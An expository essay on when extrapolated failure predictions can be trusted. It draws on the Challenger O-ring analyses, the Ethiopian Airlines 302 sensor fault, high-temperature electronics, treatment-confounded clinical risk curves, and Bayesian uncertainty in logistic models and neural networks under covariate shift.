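Draper found that all the models except the last fit the flight data well and are almost indistinguishable between 53 °F and 81 °F. The data are strong evidence against the last model but barely favour any of the first three over the others. Combining all six leaves the average at 0.88, as in the original analysis, but widens the 90% interval to 0.33–1. The combined prediction carries about as much information as one observation at 31 °F, instead of three.

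Draper argues that adding models can widen the interval but cannot remove all information, because monotonicity limits how wide it can get. Lavine had also analysed the data without choosing a curve, assuming only that the outcomes were independent and that cold never reduces the probability of damage. This put the probability of erosion at 31 °F between 0.33 and 1. The lower end matches the rate at 53 °F, where two of six rings had erosion. The data do not favour any value within this range.

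The lower end of Lavine's range is an estimate from a small sample. If we apply the same 95% standard as for the component and use only those six rings, the lower bound on the probability of erosion is about 0.06. Monotonicity can only extend the bound we have at the edge of the data, and six rings give a weak one. The component example is better supported if the engineers tested dozens of hot components, but Heiss and colleagues don't give a number.

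Knowing the direction of a trend is useful even when the model allows the trend to curve. The quadratic model gives the lowest average prediction of any model that fits well because it allows damage to become less likely again in extreme cold. An engineer who is sure that cold never helps can rule this out, and the remaining predictions will be higher.

The case against launching still holds, since Draper found that the additional uncertainty puts even more of the probability on unacceptable levels of risk. A decision to postpone is easier to justify than a precise probability, because the decision only requires that the risk be too high.

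### Letting experts fill the gap

If the data can't determine the curve below 53 °F, experts have to supply the missing information. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) propose that a group of experts agree on a prior probability of O-ring damage. The model combines this judgement with the flight data to calculate several posterior probabilities of damage at 31 °F, each assuming a different strength of the temperature effect. A decision-maker can choose one of these values or use a lower bound.

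Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz intend their model to replace both logistic regression and Lavine's approach. They argue that logistic regression and its relatives are inherently unsuited to forecasting outside the sampled range when the forecast must also use expert judgement. Their method has the advantage of making the critical assumption explicit. A logistic curve also assumes a particular strength of temperature effect at 31 °F, but takes it from the slope between 53 °F and 81 °F, so nobody has to defend it. Still, asking experts can't supply knowledge they lack, and the experts on the teleconference disagreed about whether temperature mattered at all.

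*Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (Fygenson, 2008) separates uncertainty about the curve within the data range from uncertainty about the curve beyond it. Data can reduce only the first. For the second, Fygenson uses the decision-maker's pessimism or optimism to limit which curves are allowed, so a pessimist and an optimist can get different probabilities at 31 °F from the same 23 flights.

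In *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook*, an editorial that accompanied the paper, Xuming He (2008) reports that two of the discussants, McCullagh and Bernardo, thought the paper needed a separate measure of how bad each outcome would be. Their objection seems logically right to me, but it needs care.

The fact that a failure could kill seven people is a reason to postpone the launch even if failure is unlikely, but it isn't evidence that failure is likely. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of failure because the stakes are high, and then demands a large safety margin, counts the stakes twice. Xuming He nevertheless defends the approach as a way of modelling risk when data are sparse, and points out that it doesn't produce a decision.

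### What engineers knew about cold rubber

The teleconference participants had information beyond the flight records. According to Cherry, Thiokol's message to NASA called the temperature data inconclusive, but Thiokol also wrote in it that colder O-rings would be harder and that harder rings would take longer to "seat", or settle into the position where they seal the joint.

The physicist Richard Feynman later demonstrated the problem at a press conference. According to Teitel, he twisted a small O-ring in a vise and dipped it in ice water, and it kept its twisted shape when he took it out. A ring in a booster joint has to spring back, because the joint flexes when the motor ignites and the rubber must follow the movement quickly enough to keep the gap closed. In one failure scenario that the Presidential Commission examined, low temperature delayed the sealing of the primary ring and allowed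 gas to leak past it.

A delay is dangerous because the backup ring is reliable only briefly. In an assessment reproduced in the National Academies Press appendix, the likelihood that the secondary ring would fail once gas had eroded through the primary ring was low for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but high after 330 milliseconds. A Thiokol engineer's chart from the night before the launch included the same concern. Cold would slow the rings' response, and if they became slow enough, the secondary ring might not seal either.

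This reveals a weakness in the committee's calculation, which used the same probabilities of blow-by and secondary erosion at 31 °F as on warmer flights because the records showed no statistically significant effect of temperature on those steps. But the records included only 24 eroded primary rings and only seven cases of blow-by after erosion. If cold rubber seals more slowly, both steps probably become more likely in the cold, so the estimates of 11% to 39% may well be too low, however well the curve for erosion fits.

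But the engineers did not know how cold it had to be for a joint to fail. *Case study*, a textbook account of the disaster, describes the concerns they presented that night as unquantified. They had good reason to think that 31 °F was worse than 53 °F, but couldn't show that a joint would fail at 31 °F, so their knowledge of the mechanism mainly supported the direction of the effect.

### What heat does to an ordinary component

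The temperature at Challenger's launch was 22 °F below a training range 28 °F wide. The component at 500 °C is 380 °C above a range 110 °C wide, so relative to the width of the data, it is more than four times as far out. We can still be much surer about the component, because ordinary electronics break down at well-known temperatures far below 500 °C.

Common tin-lead solder melts at 183 °C, and the usual lead-free solders melt at roughly 220 °C. Melting alone doesn't show that a component will fail, since components routinely survive a brief pass through a soldering oven at about 250 °C. But they are unpowered in the oven, and the solder hardens again afterwards. At 500 °C, a component would have to work while its solder is liquid.

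Most chips are also encased in epoxy, a plastic that typically softens below 200 °C and breaks down chemically before it reaches 500 °C.

Ordinary silicon chips also stop working properly at high temperatures, and manufacturers commonly rate them for no more than 125 °C or 150 °C. A chip works because small amounts of added impurities control how many mobile electric charges each region contains. Heat frees additional charges, and at 500 °C pure silicon has millions of times as many as at room temperature. In regions with few added impurities, the charges freed by heat far outnumber those the impurities supply, and the transistors can no longer switch current off reliably.

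To keep working, a component would have to survive all of these problems. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 5% chance of surviving each one. If the three chances are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. So we can be very sure that the component fails without being very sure about solder, epoxy or silicon individually.

The multiplication is valid only if the chances are independent, and they might not be. Engineers can make components designed to survive 500 °C, and such a component would avoid all three problems at once. If one component in a thousand is of this kind, the chance of survival is at least one in a thousand, however many more mechanisms we add to the list. This is still a small number, but unlike 2 in 10^35, it is one that an engineer could check.

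Adding more fitted curves doesn't help in the same way. The logistic, probit and complementary log-log curves all give a high probability of erosion at 31 °F. But they are all fitted to the same 23 flights and assume that the trend continues, so if it doesn't, all three are wrong.

Draper describes an expensive example of this. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University used ten leading economic models to forecast the price of oil. Under the group's main scenario, the forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The ten models differed, but these forecasts all used the same scenario for factors such as supply, demand and economic growth, so their agreement did not protect against a mistake in the scenario.

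The evidence about solder, epoxy and silicon comes from separate experiments, most of them unrelated to the components in the training data. People have also made many of those observations at or near the temperatures in question. A reading of 500 °C is far outside the classifier's training range, but people who work with electronics routinely melt solder. By contrast, nobody had launched a shuttle at 31 °F before Challenger.

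## The premises behind a confident extrapolation and how each can fail

The estimate that a component has a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving 500 °C applies to an ordinary component that really is that hot. A classifier only receives a number from a thermometer. Before that number can make failure nearly certain, four other things have to be true:

1. The recorded value is true.
2. The component is of the same kind as those our knowledge is about.
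3. The mechanism that destroys such components keeps acting at 500 °C, and nothing reverses the damage.
4. Nobody intervenes because the value is extreme.

Uncertainty about any premise limits how confident anyone can be in the conclusion. If there is a 1% chance that the temperature reading is false, and a component at a normal temperature has a 2% chance of failing anyway, the probability of failure can't exceed 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.99, however much is known about solder.

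The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, whether or not the premises are independent. If each of four premises has a 0.5% chance of being false, the probability that all four hold is at least 98%. That is high, but far less certain than a logit of 80 implies.

### The recorded value is true

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

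According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), both angle-of-attack sensors gave normal values during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff, the left reading fell to 11.1° and rose to 35.7°, then jumped to 74.5° in three quarters of a second. The right reading peaked at 15.3°. An airliner that has just left the runway can't change its angle of attack by nearly 40 degrees in under a second, so anyone comparing the two readings would have had good reason to distrust the left one.

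The software that acted on the reading, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), relied on one sensor at a time and made no such comparison. It lowered the aircraft's nose when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS was not a learned model but a fixed rule that treated any reading above a threshold as a sign of a coming stall, and 74.5° was far above the threshold.

After the pilots began retracting the flaps and the autopilot disengaged, an automatic command pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Three more followed. One had no effect, apparently because the crew had switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer, but after the last one the nose eventually pointed 40° down. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that erroneous angle-of-attack information had activated MCAS on this flight and on Lion Air flight 610, which had crashed the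 previous October. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Ethiopia Releases Preliminary Accident Report in Flight 302 Crash* (2019) quotes his statement.

Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed. In their final report, the Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production, which they believed had caused the sensor's heater to fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) found that the evidence did not support this. It concluded that the sensor's vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow, broke off when it hit something, most likely a bird.

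The flight recorder logged a change in the left heater's status a few seconds after the readings diverged. That could fit either explanation, because a vane that breaks off could take its heater with it. Both sides agree that the reading was false and that MCAS played a role in the crash, but the cause of a sensor fault affects how often to expect another and whether a second sensor would reveal it.

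### How a rare fault can outweigh a rare event

Let's return to the component and use some invented numbers. A component really reaches 500 °C in 1 of 100,000 readings. In 1 of 10,000 readings, the component is at a normal temperature but a faulty sensor shows 500 °C. The component has a 0.999 probability of failing if the heat is real and a 0.02 probability if it isn't. A million readings would then contain, on average:

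| Cause of the 500 °C reading | Number of readings | Components that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real heat | 10 | 9.99 |
| Sensor fault | 100 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 11.99 |

The probability of failure after a reading of 500 °C is 11.99 / 110, or about 11%. We know as much as before about what heat does to electronics, but ten out of every eleven such readings come from broken sensors. For the probability of failure to reach 99%, real readings of 500 °C would have to be more than 100 times as common as false ones.

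A classifier trained on accurate temperatures can't account for inaccurate readings. It estimates the probability of failure given the temperature, but the operator needs the probability given the reading. The two are nearly equal between 10 °C and 120 °C, where most readings are accurate, but they can be very different at 500 °C.

A second thermometer helps a lot if its faults are independent of the first's. Both would then falsely show 500 °C in only 1 of 100 million readings. If both do show 500 °C, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the heat is real, and the probability of failure rises to 99.8%. But if one fault in ten affects both thermometers, perhaps because they share a power supply, both falsely show 500 °C as often as real heat occurs, and the probability of failure is only 51%. An electrical defect could affect several sensors at once, while a bird would probably hit only one vane.

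Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5° or more. On flight 302 they differed by 59°. A plausible rate of change, or signs of heat in neighbouring components, would also be useful evidence. A sensor's good record is less reassuring, since the left sensor on flight 302 had been giving normal values moments before the two diverged.

Discarding impossible values is the easiest check, but it only catches the worst faults. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, a 2007 study of Google's disk drives, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso mention drives that reported temperatures hotter than the surface of the sun. They removed all the data from any such drive, because one absurd value casts doubt on the others. But they kept suspiciously large error counts, which might be signs of serious trouble. A component can reach 500 °C in a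 fire, so a filter that removes only impossible values would keep a 500 °C reading even if it came from a faulty sensor.

If the reading is false, it gives no reason to expect the component to fail. The component's temperature is then unknown but probably ordinary, and its chance of failing falls back to 2%.

### The component is of the same kind

Nearly everything we know about solder, epoxy and silicon at 500 °C concerns ordinary electronics, but NASA has built circuits that work at this temperature for more than a year. In *Yearlong 500 °C Operational Demonstration of Up-scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits*, Neudeck, Spry and colleagues describe leaving seven powered chips in ovens at 500 °C. Two were memory chips and five were clock chips, which generate timing signals.

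| Chip | Hours at 500 °C | Status at the time of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | 1,525 | Test suspended to free the oven |
| Memory 2 | 10,100 | Running |
| Clock 1 | 470 | Failed |
| Clock 2 | 10,500 | Running |
| Clock 3A | 9,677 | Running |
| Clock 3B | 9,677 | Running |
| Clock 3C | 2,090 | Failed |

All four chips still running had lasted more than a year (8,760 hours). They were simple circuits with 175 or 195 transistors each, but Neudeck and colleagues had previously achieved such durability only with 24 transistors.

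The chips are made of silicon carbide, where freeing an electric charge takes far more energy than in silicon, so heat doesn't flood the transistors with unwanted charges at 500 °C. The chips also have ceramic packages instead of epoxy ones.

Researchers at Kyoto University have since gone further with a new transistor design that works reliably at up to 600 °C (Electronics Online, *Novel silicon carbide transistors operate at 600°C*, 2026).

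Heat-tolerant components may be extremely rare overall but much more common at high temperatures, because people install them in places that get very hot. Suppose one component in a thousand is heat-tolerant, and these components work inside engines, where half of their readings are 500 °C. Ordinary components reach 500 °C in only 1 of 100,000 readings, when something goes wrong. A million readings, spread evenly over all the components, would include about 10 from ordinary components at 500 °C and 500 from heat-tolerant ones. If all the ordinary components fail at that temperature and none of the heat-tolerant ones do, the probability of failure at 500 °C is about 2%.

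The best evidence for this premise is therefore information about the individual component, such as its part number. The training data also provide some support. A silicon carbide chip would have survived at 110 °C, so if every component above 100 °C failed, probably few or none of them were silicon carbide chips. This evidence applies to the new component only if it comes from the same stock and nobody picked it for a hot location.

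If the component turns out to be heat-tolerant, the prediction is probably wrong, at least for a while. Even these chips eventually fail. Neudeck and colleagues found cracks in the insulating layers of the clock chip that had failed after 470 hours. They think oxygen gets in through such cracks and corrodes the metal beneath until it no longer conducts. *Experimentally Observed Electrical Durability of 4H-SiC JFET ICs* also attributes failures between 500 °C and 700 °C to thermal stress.

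The prediction "fails at 500 °C" is incomplete without a period of time. Whether that period is an hour or a year hardly matters for an ordinary component, but a silicon carbide chip could survive an hour at that temperature and still fail within ten years.

### The mechanism keeps acting and nothing reverses it

Heat can repair a memory chip, even though it seems obvious that extra heat would be bad for one. Flash memory, which phones and solid-state drives use, stores data as electric charge in tiny cells. A thin layer of oxide keeps the charge in place. Each round of writing and erasing data damages this layer slightly, until the charge leaks out too quickly for the cell to be useful.

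Researchers at Macronix, a Taiwanese chipmaker, built flash memory with tiny heaters inside. *Taiwan engineers defeat limits of flash memory* (2012) describes how they repaired worn cells by heating them to more than 800 °C for a few milliseconds. The memory lasted for over 100 million cycles of writing and erasing. The Register (2012) adds that it showed no signs of trouble at that point, and that the researchers had run out of time to continue the test.

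But the researchers' summary, also quoted in The Register, gives a limit of about 400 °C for a completed memory device. Semiconductor Digest explains that the heaters work because they heat only the immediate surroundings of the gate, the part that controls each cell. The effect of 800 °C thus depends on where the heat is and how long it lasts, which a single temperature reading doesn't show.

Lower temperatures can also repair flash memory. In *Life-after-Death*, Buddhanoy, Pasricha and Ray (2024) wore out ordinary commercial chips with 1,000 cycles, the manufacturer's limit, and then baked them at 120 °C for half an hour. The error rate in a later storage test fell from about 1% to 0.4%, and the chips could handle roughly 300 more cycles before they were worn out again. Heating these chips to the top of our component's training range made failure less likely.

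Oddly, Buddhanoy and colleagues used the same treatment, half an hour at 120 °C, to imitate ageing. Stored charge leaks faster when a chip is hot, so a short bake can stand in for months on a shelf. They converted one into the other with the Arrhenius model, a standard formula for how heat speeds up a process:

speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the process responds to heat. If E is 1 electronvolt, going from 25 °C to 120 °C speeds up the leak about 12,000 times, so half an hour at 120 °C corresponds to roughly eight months at 25 °C. If E were 0.7 electronvolts, it would correspond to about 15 days.

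Heat makes a chip lose its stored data but also repairs the cells that hold it. Whether heat "damages" the chip depends on whether failure means losing the data already stored or being unable to store new data.

### When the cause of failure changes

Manufacturers can't wait ten years to find out whether a product lasts ten years, so they test it at a higher temperature or voltage and calculate how long it would last in normal use. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, write that engineers typically justify this extrapolation, "correctly or incorrectly", with physical models or with a fitted curve combined with enough experience of similar products. Meeker and Escobar (1998) had already warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that such predictions "raise serious concerns".

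Extrapolation is particularly dangerous when a product may fail for one reason in the test and another in normal use. Take an imaginary chip that can fail through either leakage or corrosion. At 120 °C, leakage destroys it in six weeks. Corrosion speeds up much less with heat, taking ten years at 25 °C and a year and a half at 120 °C. Every chip in a test at 120 °C would therefore fail from leakage, long before corrosion became visible. Using leakage's activation energy of 1 electronvolt, engineers would calculate a life of about 1,400 years at 25 °C, but corrosion would destroy the chips after ten years.

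The prediction for the component at 500 °C goes in the opposite direction, from moderate temperatures to extreme heat. Changes in the cause of failure are much less worrying here, because more heat may well introduce a new way to fail, but that wouldn't help the component survive. The prediction would be wrong only if the old mechanism stopped or reversed and no new one took its place. An engineer who predicts that a product will survive has to rule out every other cause of failure, because any one of them would make the prediction wrong.

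In the component example, the cause of failure at 500 °C is almost certainly different from the cause in the training data. The training components that failed were too cool for their solder to melt, so something else must have made them fail. Melting solder is a good reason to expect failure at 500 °C, but it doesn't explain the trend in the training data.

The Arrhenius model doesn't account for such a change. For leaking charge, its formula makes one second at 500 °C equivalent to about 770 years at room temperature. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the wrong process, because an ordinary chip at 500 °C would have more serious problems than leaking charge.

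A later list of pitfalls that Meeker helped compile includes extreme extrapolation and interactions between the conditions that speed up failure. For instance, heat and moisture together can do damage that neither would do alone, so changes in other variables also matter.

### Disk drives that failed more often when cool

Even a well-established effect can be absent from real data. Engineers had long considered temperature the most important environmental influence on disk drives, and earlier work had suggested that a 15 °C increase could nearly double the failure rate. Pinheiro and colleagues checked this by recording the temperatures of more than 100,000 drives in Google's data centres every few minutes for nine months.

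Drives with the lowest average temperatures failed more often than those at moderate temperatures. The failure rate rose with temperature only at the high end of the range, and only slightly. Heat had a clearer effect on drives that were three or four years old.

These observations don't come from an experiment, so they don't prove that cold harms disk drives. The cool drives may have differed from the others in another way that affected failure. Pinheiro and colleagues found that the mix of drive models didn't explain the result, and suspected that at moderate temperatures other factors affected failure much more than heat did.

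A logistic curve fitted only to the cool and moderate drives would show drives becoming less likely to fail as temperature rises. Extended to 500 °C, it would give a drive almost no chance of failing, which is absurd, even though the data are real and the curve might fit them well. The guaranteed minimum that comes from assuming a monotone relation would also be unreliable, because the relation in these data isn't monotone.

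Still, none of this makes it likely that a disk drive would survive 500 °C. The weak trend defeats an argument based only on that trend, but not one based on materials melting and decomposing. The repaired flash cells don't defeat the materials argument either, because the chip around them couldn't survive such heat for long.

The best support for the third premise therefore comes from tests at or near the temperature in question, followed by an examination of what broke. Neudeck and colleagues did this when they examined their failed chip under a microscope. If a different mechanism destroys the component, our explanation is wrong but the prediction is still correct. The prediction is wrong if the damage reverses and nothing else destroys the component.

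### Nobody intervenes because the value is extreme

Pinheiro and colleagues counted a drive as failed if someone replaced it during a repair. They cite an earlier study in which manufacturers found no defect in 15% to 60% of the drives that customers considered failed. Recorded outcomes therefore depend partly on what people do, and people often act differently when a value is extreme.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital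 that relied on the model might have sent them home without that treatment.

The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers assumed that these had learned the same rule, that asthma was protective, and decided that the networks were too risky to use because nobody could tell what else they had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the rule, but the researchers could see the mistake and correct it by changing a single number.

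Asthma is either present or absent, but Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues found the same effect in measurements that can take extreme values (*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, 2025; preprint 2022). One is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. APACHE II, a common score of how ill intensive-care patients are, treats higher creatinine as more dangerous. In records of 76,540 hospital stays, however, risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, jumped at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL.

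Sodium follows a similar pattern. The risk of death rises once sodium exceeds the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but starts to fall at about 150, where doctors give more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower recorded risk than patients at 145.

It is easy to construct a curve like this with invented numbers. Here, treatment always cuts the risk of death by two thirds, but doctors mostly give it to patients with extreme values:

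| | Moderate value | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Risk with treatment | 10% | 20% |
| Share of patients treated | 10% | 90% |
| Recorded risk | 28% | 24% |

The extreme value is twice as dangerous, yet its recorded risk is lower. A classifier trained on these records would correctly predict what happens to patients under the current rules. If a hospital used those predictions to decide whom to treat, it might withhold treatment from patients with extreme values, and their risk would rise towards 60%.

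Not every dip at the end of a curve comes from treatment. Caruana and colleagues also found an apparent fall in risk above age 100, but the data included very few patients over 95, and they suspected the fall wasn't real. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can produce false jumps and that proving the role of treatment would require prospective studies. The sodium pattern appears in three datasets, which is reassuring, although all three come from the same hospital system. The more persuasive evidence is that treatment increases at about the levels where risk falls.

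Someone might notice the component's 500 °C reading and cut the power or start the cooling. Whether this helps depends on how fast the damage happens. Kidney failure usually leaves doctors time to begin dialysis, but cooling a component won't undo the damage once its packaging has decomposed. Someone would have to intervene while it was still heating up, so the possibility of intervention only slightly weakens the prediction. For a patient with very high sodium, that possibility can invalidate the prediction.

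A prediction of what would happen without intervention can remain correct even when someone intervenes and prevents the outcome. A doctor who expects an untreated patient to die has good reason to treat them, and the patient's survival doesn't prove the doctor wrong. A classifier's designers therefore need to decide whether "fails" means "fails if nobody acts" or "fails under our usual procedures", and choose training data to match. Results from a laboratory oven with no automatic cut-off would support the first kind of prediction. Maintenance records from a factory that shuts down overheated machines can support only the second kind, and only while the factory keeps shutting them down.

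## Moving along a known trend and moving across it

A factory's maintenance records would probably contain more than temperatures. They might also list the humidity around each component, the current through it and the weight of the board it sits on. A new component can be unusual in one or more of these measurements.

Heiss and colleagues add a more general example in the appendix that describes the overheated component. In its training data, label A becomes steadily more likely as inputs move in a direction v, and we know nothing else about the problem. One new input lies exceptionally far out in direction v. Another lies just as far from the data, but in a direction perpendicular to v.

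Heiss and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty for the input along v should be below its maximum, because many real trends continue, which makes A a better guess than any other label. It should still be above its minimum, because some trends stop and a region full of labelled examples should have less uncertainty. The input at right angles to v should usually have more uncertainty than the input along v, because the trend provides no evidence about its label.

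This argument relies on intuition, without figures on how often trends continue. Some clearly don't, since the recorded risk of death fell at the highest creatinine levels. But ranking the two inputs requires only the weak assumption that trends continue more often than they reverse.

### A formula for confidence in each direction

Suppose the logit is linear, so it equals w·x, the sum of each input in x times its slope in w. After training, the posterior for the slopes is normal with mean m and covariance matrix V, which describes how uncertain the slopes are and how their errors are related. The logit at x is then also normal, with mean m·x and variance xᵀVx.

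The probability of the label is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution. There is no exact formula for it, but temporarily replacing the sigmoid with a probit curve gives a good approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues take from earlier work:

probability ≈ σ(z), where z = m·x / √(1 + (π/8) xᵀVx)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Uncertainty about the slopes pulls the logit towards zero but never changes its sign, so the most likely label stays the same.

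Now move a distance r from the centre of the data in a direction u, where u has length 1. Substituting x = ru gives

z = r (m·u) / √(1 + (π/8) r² uᵀVu)

Near the centre, the 1 under the root dominates and confidence grows with distance. Far out, the 1 is negligible and r cancels, so confidence approaches a limit:

limiting confidence = σ(|m·u| / √((π/8) uᵀVu))

The numerator contains the estimated slope in direction u, and uᵀVu is the variance of that slope. The limit therefore depends on how large the slope is compared with our uncertainty about it.

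Suppose a model has two inputs, temperature and humidity. The temperature slope is 3, with a variance of 0.25. The humidity slope is 0.2, with a larger variance of 4 because humidity hardly changed during the tests. In symbols, m = (3, 0.2) and V = diag(0.25, 4).

| Direction | Estimated slope | Variance of the slope | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter only | 3 | 0.25 | 0.9999 |
| More humid only | 0.2 | 4 | 0.54 |
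| Hotter and more humid by equal amounts | 2.26 | 2.13 | 0.92 |

Far enough from the training data, any particular slope gives a probability close to 0 or 1, depending on its sign. The exact limit of the predicted probability is therefore the posterior probability that the slope has its more likely sign. For humidity, that is 0.54, and the epistemic uncertainty is almost 1 bit. For temperature, the probability of the opposite sign is one in a billion, so the 0.9999 in the table is slightly too low.

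The model ranks the two directions as Heiss and colleagues want, but it leaves practically no uncertainty along the trend. They expect the same from an ensemble of logistic regressions, where both kinds of uncertainty vanish far out in direction v. This happens because the posterior covers only uncertainty about the slope, under the assumption that one slope applies at every temperature. If we think there is a 5% chance that the trend has no predictive value beyond the training range, which would leave even odds there, our confidence can't exceed 0.975, however precisely we know the slope within that range.

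### Hot and humid at once

The confidence of 0.92 for a component that is both very hot and very humid depends on the assumption that the effects of heat and humidity add up. In an additive model, enough humidity could cancel out any amount of heat. The posterior assigns about 6% probability to slopes for which humidity protects components more strongly than heat harms them.

For an ordinary component at 500 °C, a confidence of 0.92 is too low, because solder melts at that temperature even in moist air. An engineer who knows that humidity never makes failure less likely can rule out negative humidity slopes, even without knowing how much harm humidity does. Confidence in failure when heat and humidity rise together is then at least as high as when heat rises alone.

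But 0.92 could also be much too high. Suppose the component is unusual because it is made of silicon carbide. The material removes the mechanism by which 500 °C would destroy the component, rather than subtracting a fixed amount from the effect of heat, so the temperature slope itself is wrong. Statisticians call this an interaction. A linear logit has no term for interactions, so its posterior contains no uncertainty about them.

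The figure also depends on the units, because "equal amounts" means one unit of humidity for each unit of temperature. If humidity rises by three units for each unit of temperature, the limiting confidence falls to 0.72. Changing the units can also change which directions are perpendicular, so the choice of distance measure matters even in this simple model.

### Harmless inputs and untested inputs

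Suppose the engineers tested components on light and heavy boards and found that board weight made no difference. Suppose also that none of the tested components had salt on them. The best estimate of the slope is zero for both board weight and salt, so the limiting formula gives a confidence of 0.5 in both directions, even though the engineers have studied the effect of board weight and know nothing about the effect of salt.

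The formula for finite distances does show the difference. If we ignore correlations between inputs, the posterior variance of a slope is

variance = 1 / (information from the data + 1 / prior variance)

The information measures how quickly the fit to the training data gets worse as the slope moves away from its best value. In logistic regression, each example contributes p(1 − p) times the square of its input value, where p is the predicted probability of failure. An example is therefore most informative when its input is far from average but its label is uncertain.

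In this example, every slope has a prior variance of 4. If the data contain 3.75 units of information about the temperature slope, its variance falls to 0.25. If they contain 99.75 units about the board weight slope, its variance falls to 0.01. Salt was zero in every training example, so the data contain no information about its slope, and the variance stays at 4.

The next table starts with a component that is 2 units hotter than average and otherwise typical, which gives it a logit of 6. It then changes one property at a time and shows the classifier's confidence that the component fails.

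| Units moved | Hotter | Heavier board | More salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Ten units of salt remove most of the confidence, while ten units of board weight barely change it. Confidence eventually drops for board weight too, because a tiny error in the slope matters when multiplied by 100. Someone who knew that board weight has no effect would fix its slope at zero and keep their confidence at 0.99.

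The salt column depends entirely on the prior. Raising the prior variance from 4 to 40 increases the variance of the temperature slope only from 0.25 to 0.26, but the variance of the salt slope rises to 40, and confidence at ten units of salt falls to 0.54. Measuring salt in milligrams instead of grams, without adjusting the prior, would have a much larger effect. Modellers often avoid such problems by dividing each input by its standard deviation in the training data, but they can't do this for salt because its standard deviation is zero.

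Tests can leave a direction uncovered even if every input varied. Suppose that the hotter components in the tests also carried more current, in exact proportion. The data determine the combined effect of heat and current, but not how much is due to each. If the two slopes are known to add up to 3 and each had a prior variance of 4, the temperature slope has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2. For a component that gets hotter without carrying more current, perhaps because of a fire, the classifier's confidence approaches only 0.84 as the temperature rises. Part of this change is in a direction that the tests never covered, even though the rising temperature looks like a continuation of the trend.

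### Should a model ignore what never varied?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that wide uncertainty about untested inputs can seriously harm a model's predictions. They studied Bayesian neural networks, using a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior unusually well.

The simplest example uses images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the corner pixels are always black and have the value 0. The network multiplies each pixel by weights, so the weights for these corners never affect a training prediction. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. When noise later brightens a corner pixel, the network multiplies the new value by an effectively random weight.

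Standard training optimizes a single set of weights, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the weights on the corner pixels don't improve the fit, the penalty pushes them to zero, and the trained network's output doesn't depend on those pixels.

This difference can greatly affect accuracy. A Bayesian network was more than 5% better than a single trained network at classifying small colour photographs. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, however, the Bayesian network classified 44% correctly and the single network 69%.

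Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior equals the prior in any direction along which the training inputs don't vary, even if that direction combines several pixels. They tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions with the least variation in the training data, which hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the ordinary one. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

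The linear model above becomes less confident when salt appears, but it still predicts failure because positive and negative salt slopes cancel in the average. A neural network, however, typically replaces negative sums with zero, so random contributions no longer cancel and can change the predicted label.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is tighter in directions where the training inputs vary less:

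prior variance in a direction = α × variance of the training inputs in that direction + ε

Here α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. With this prior on the first layer of weights, the Bayesian networks became much more robust and often matched ensembles of ordinary networks. However, a Bayesian network with this prior still did worse than a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. The experiments also used fairly small networks because sampling takes a lot of computation.

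If we apply the remedy to the component by lowering the prior variance for salt from 4 to 0.01, the salt column in the table becomes identical to the board-weight column. The model is then 99% confident about a component with ten units of salt, just as it would be if engineers had tested salt and found it harmless.

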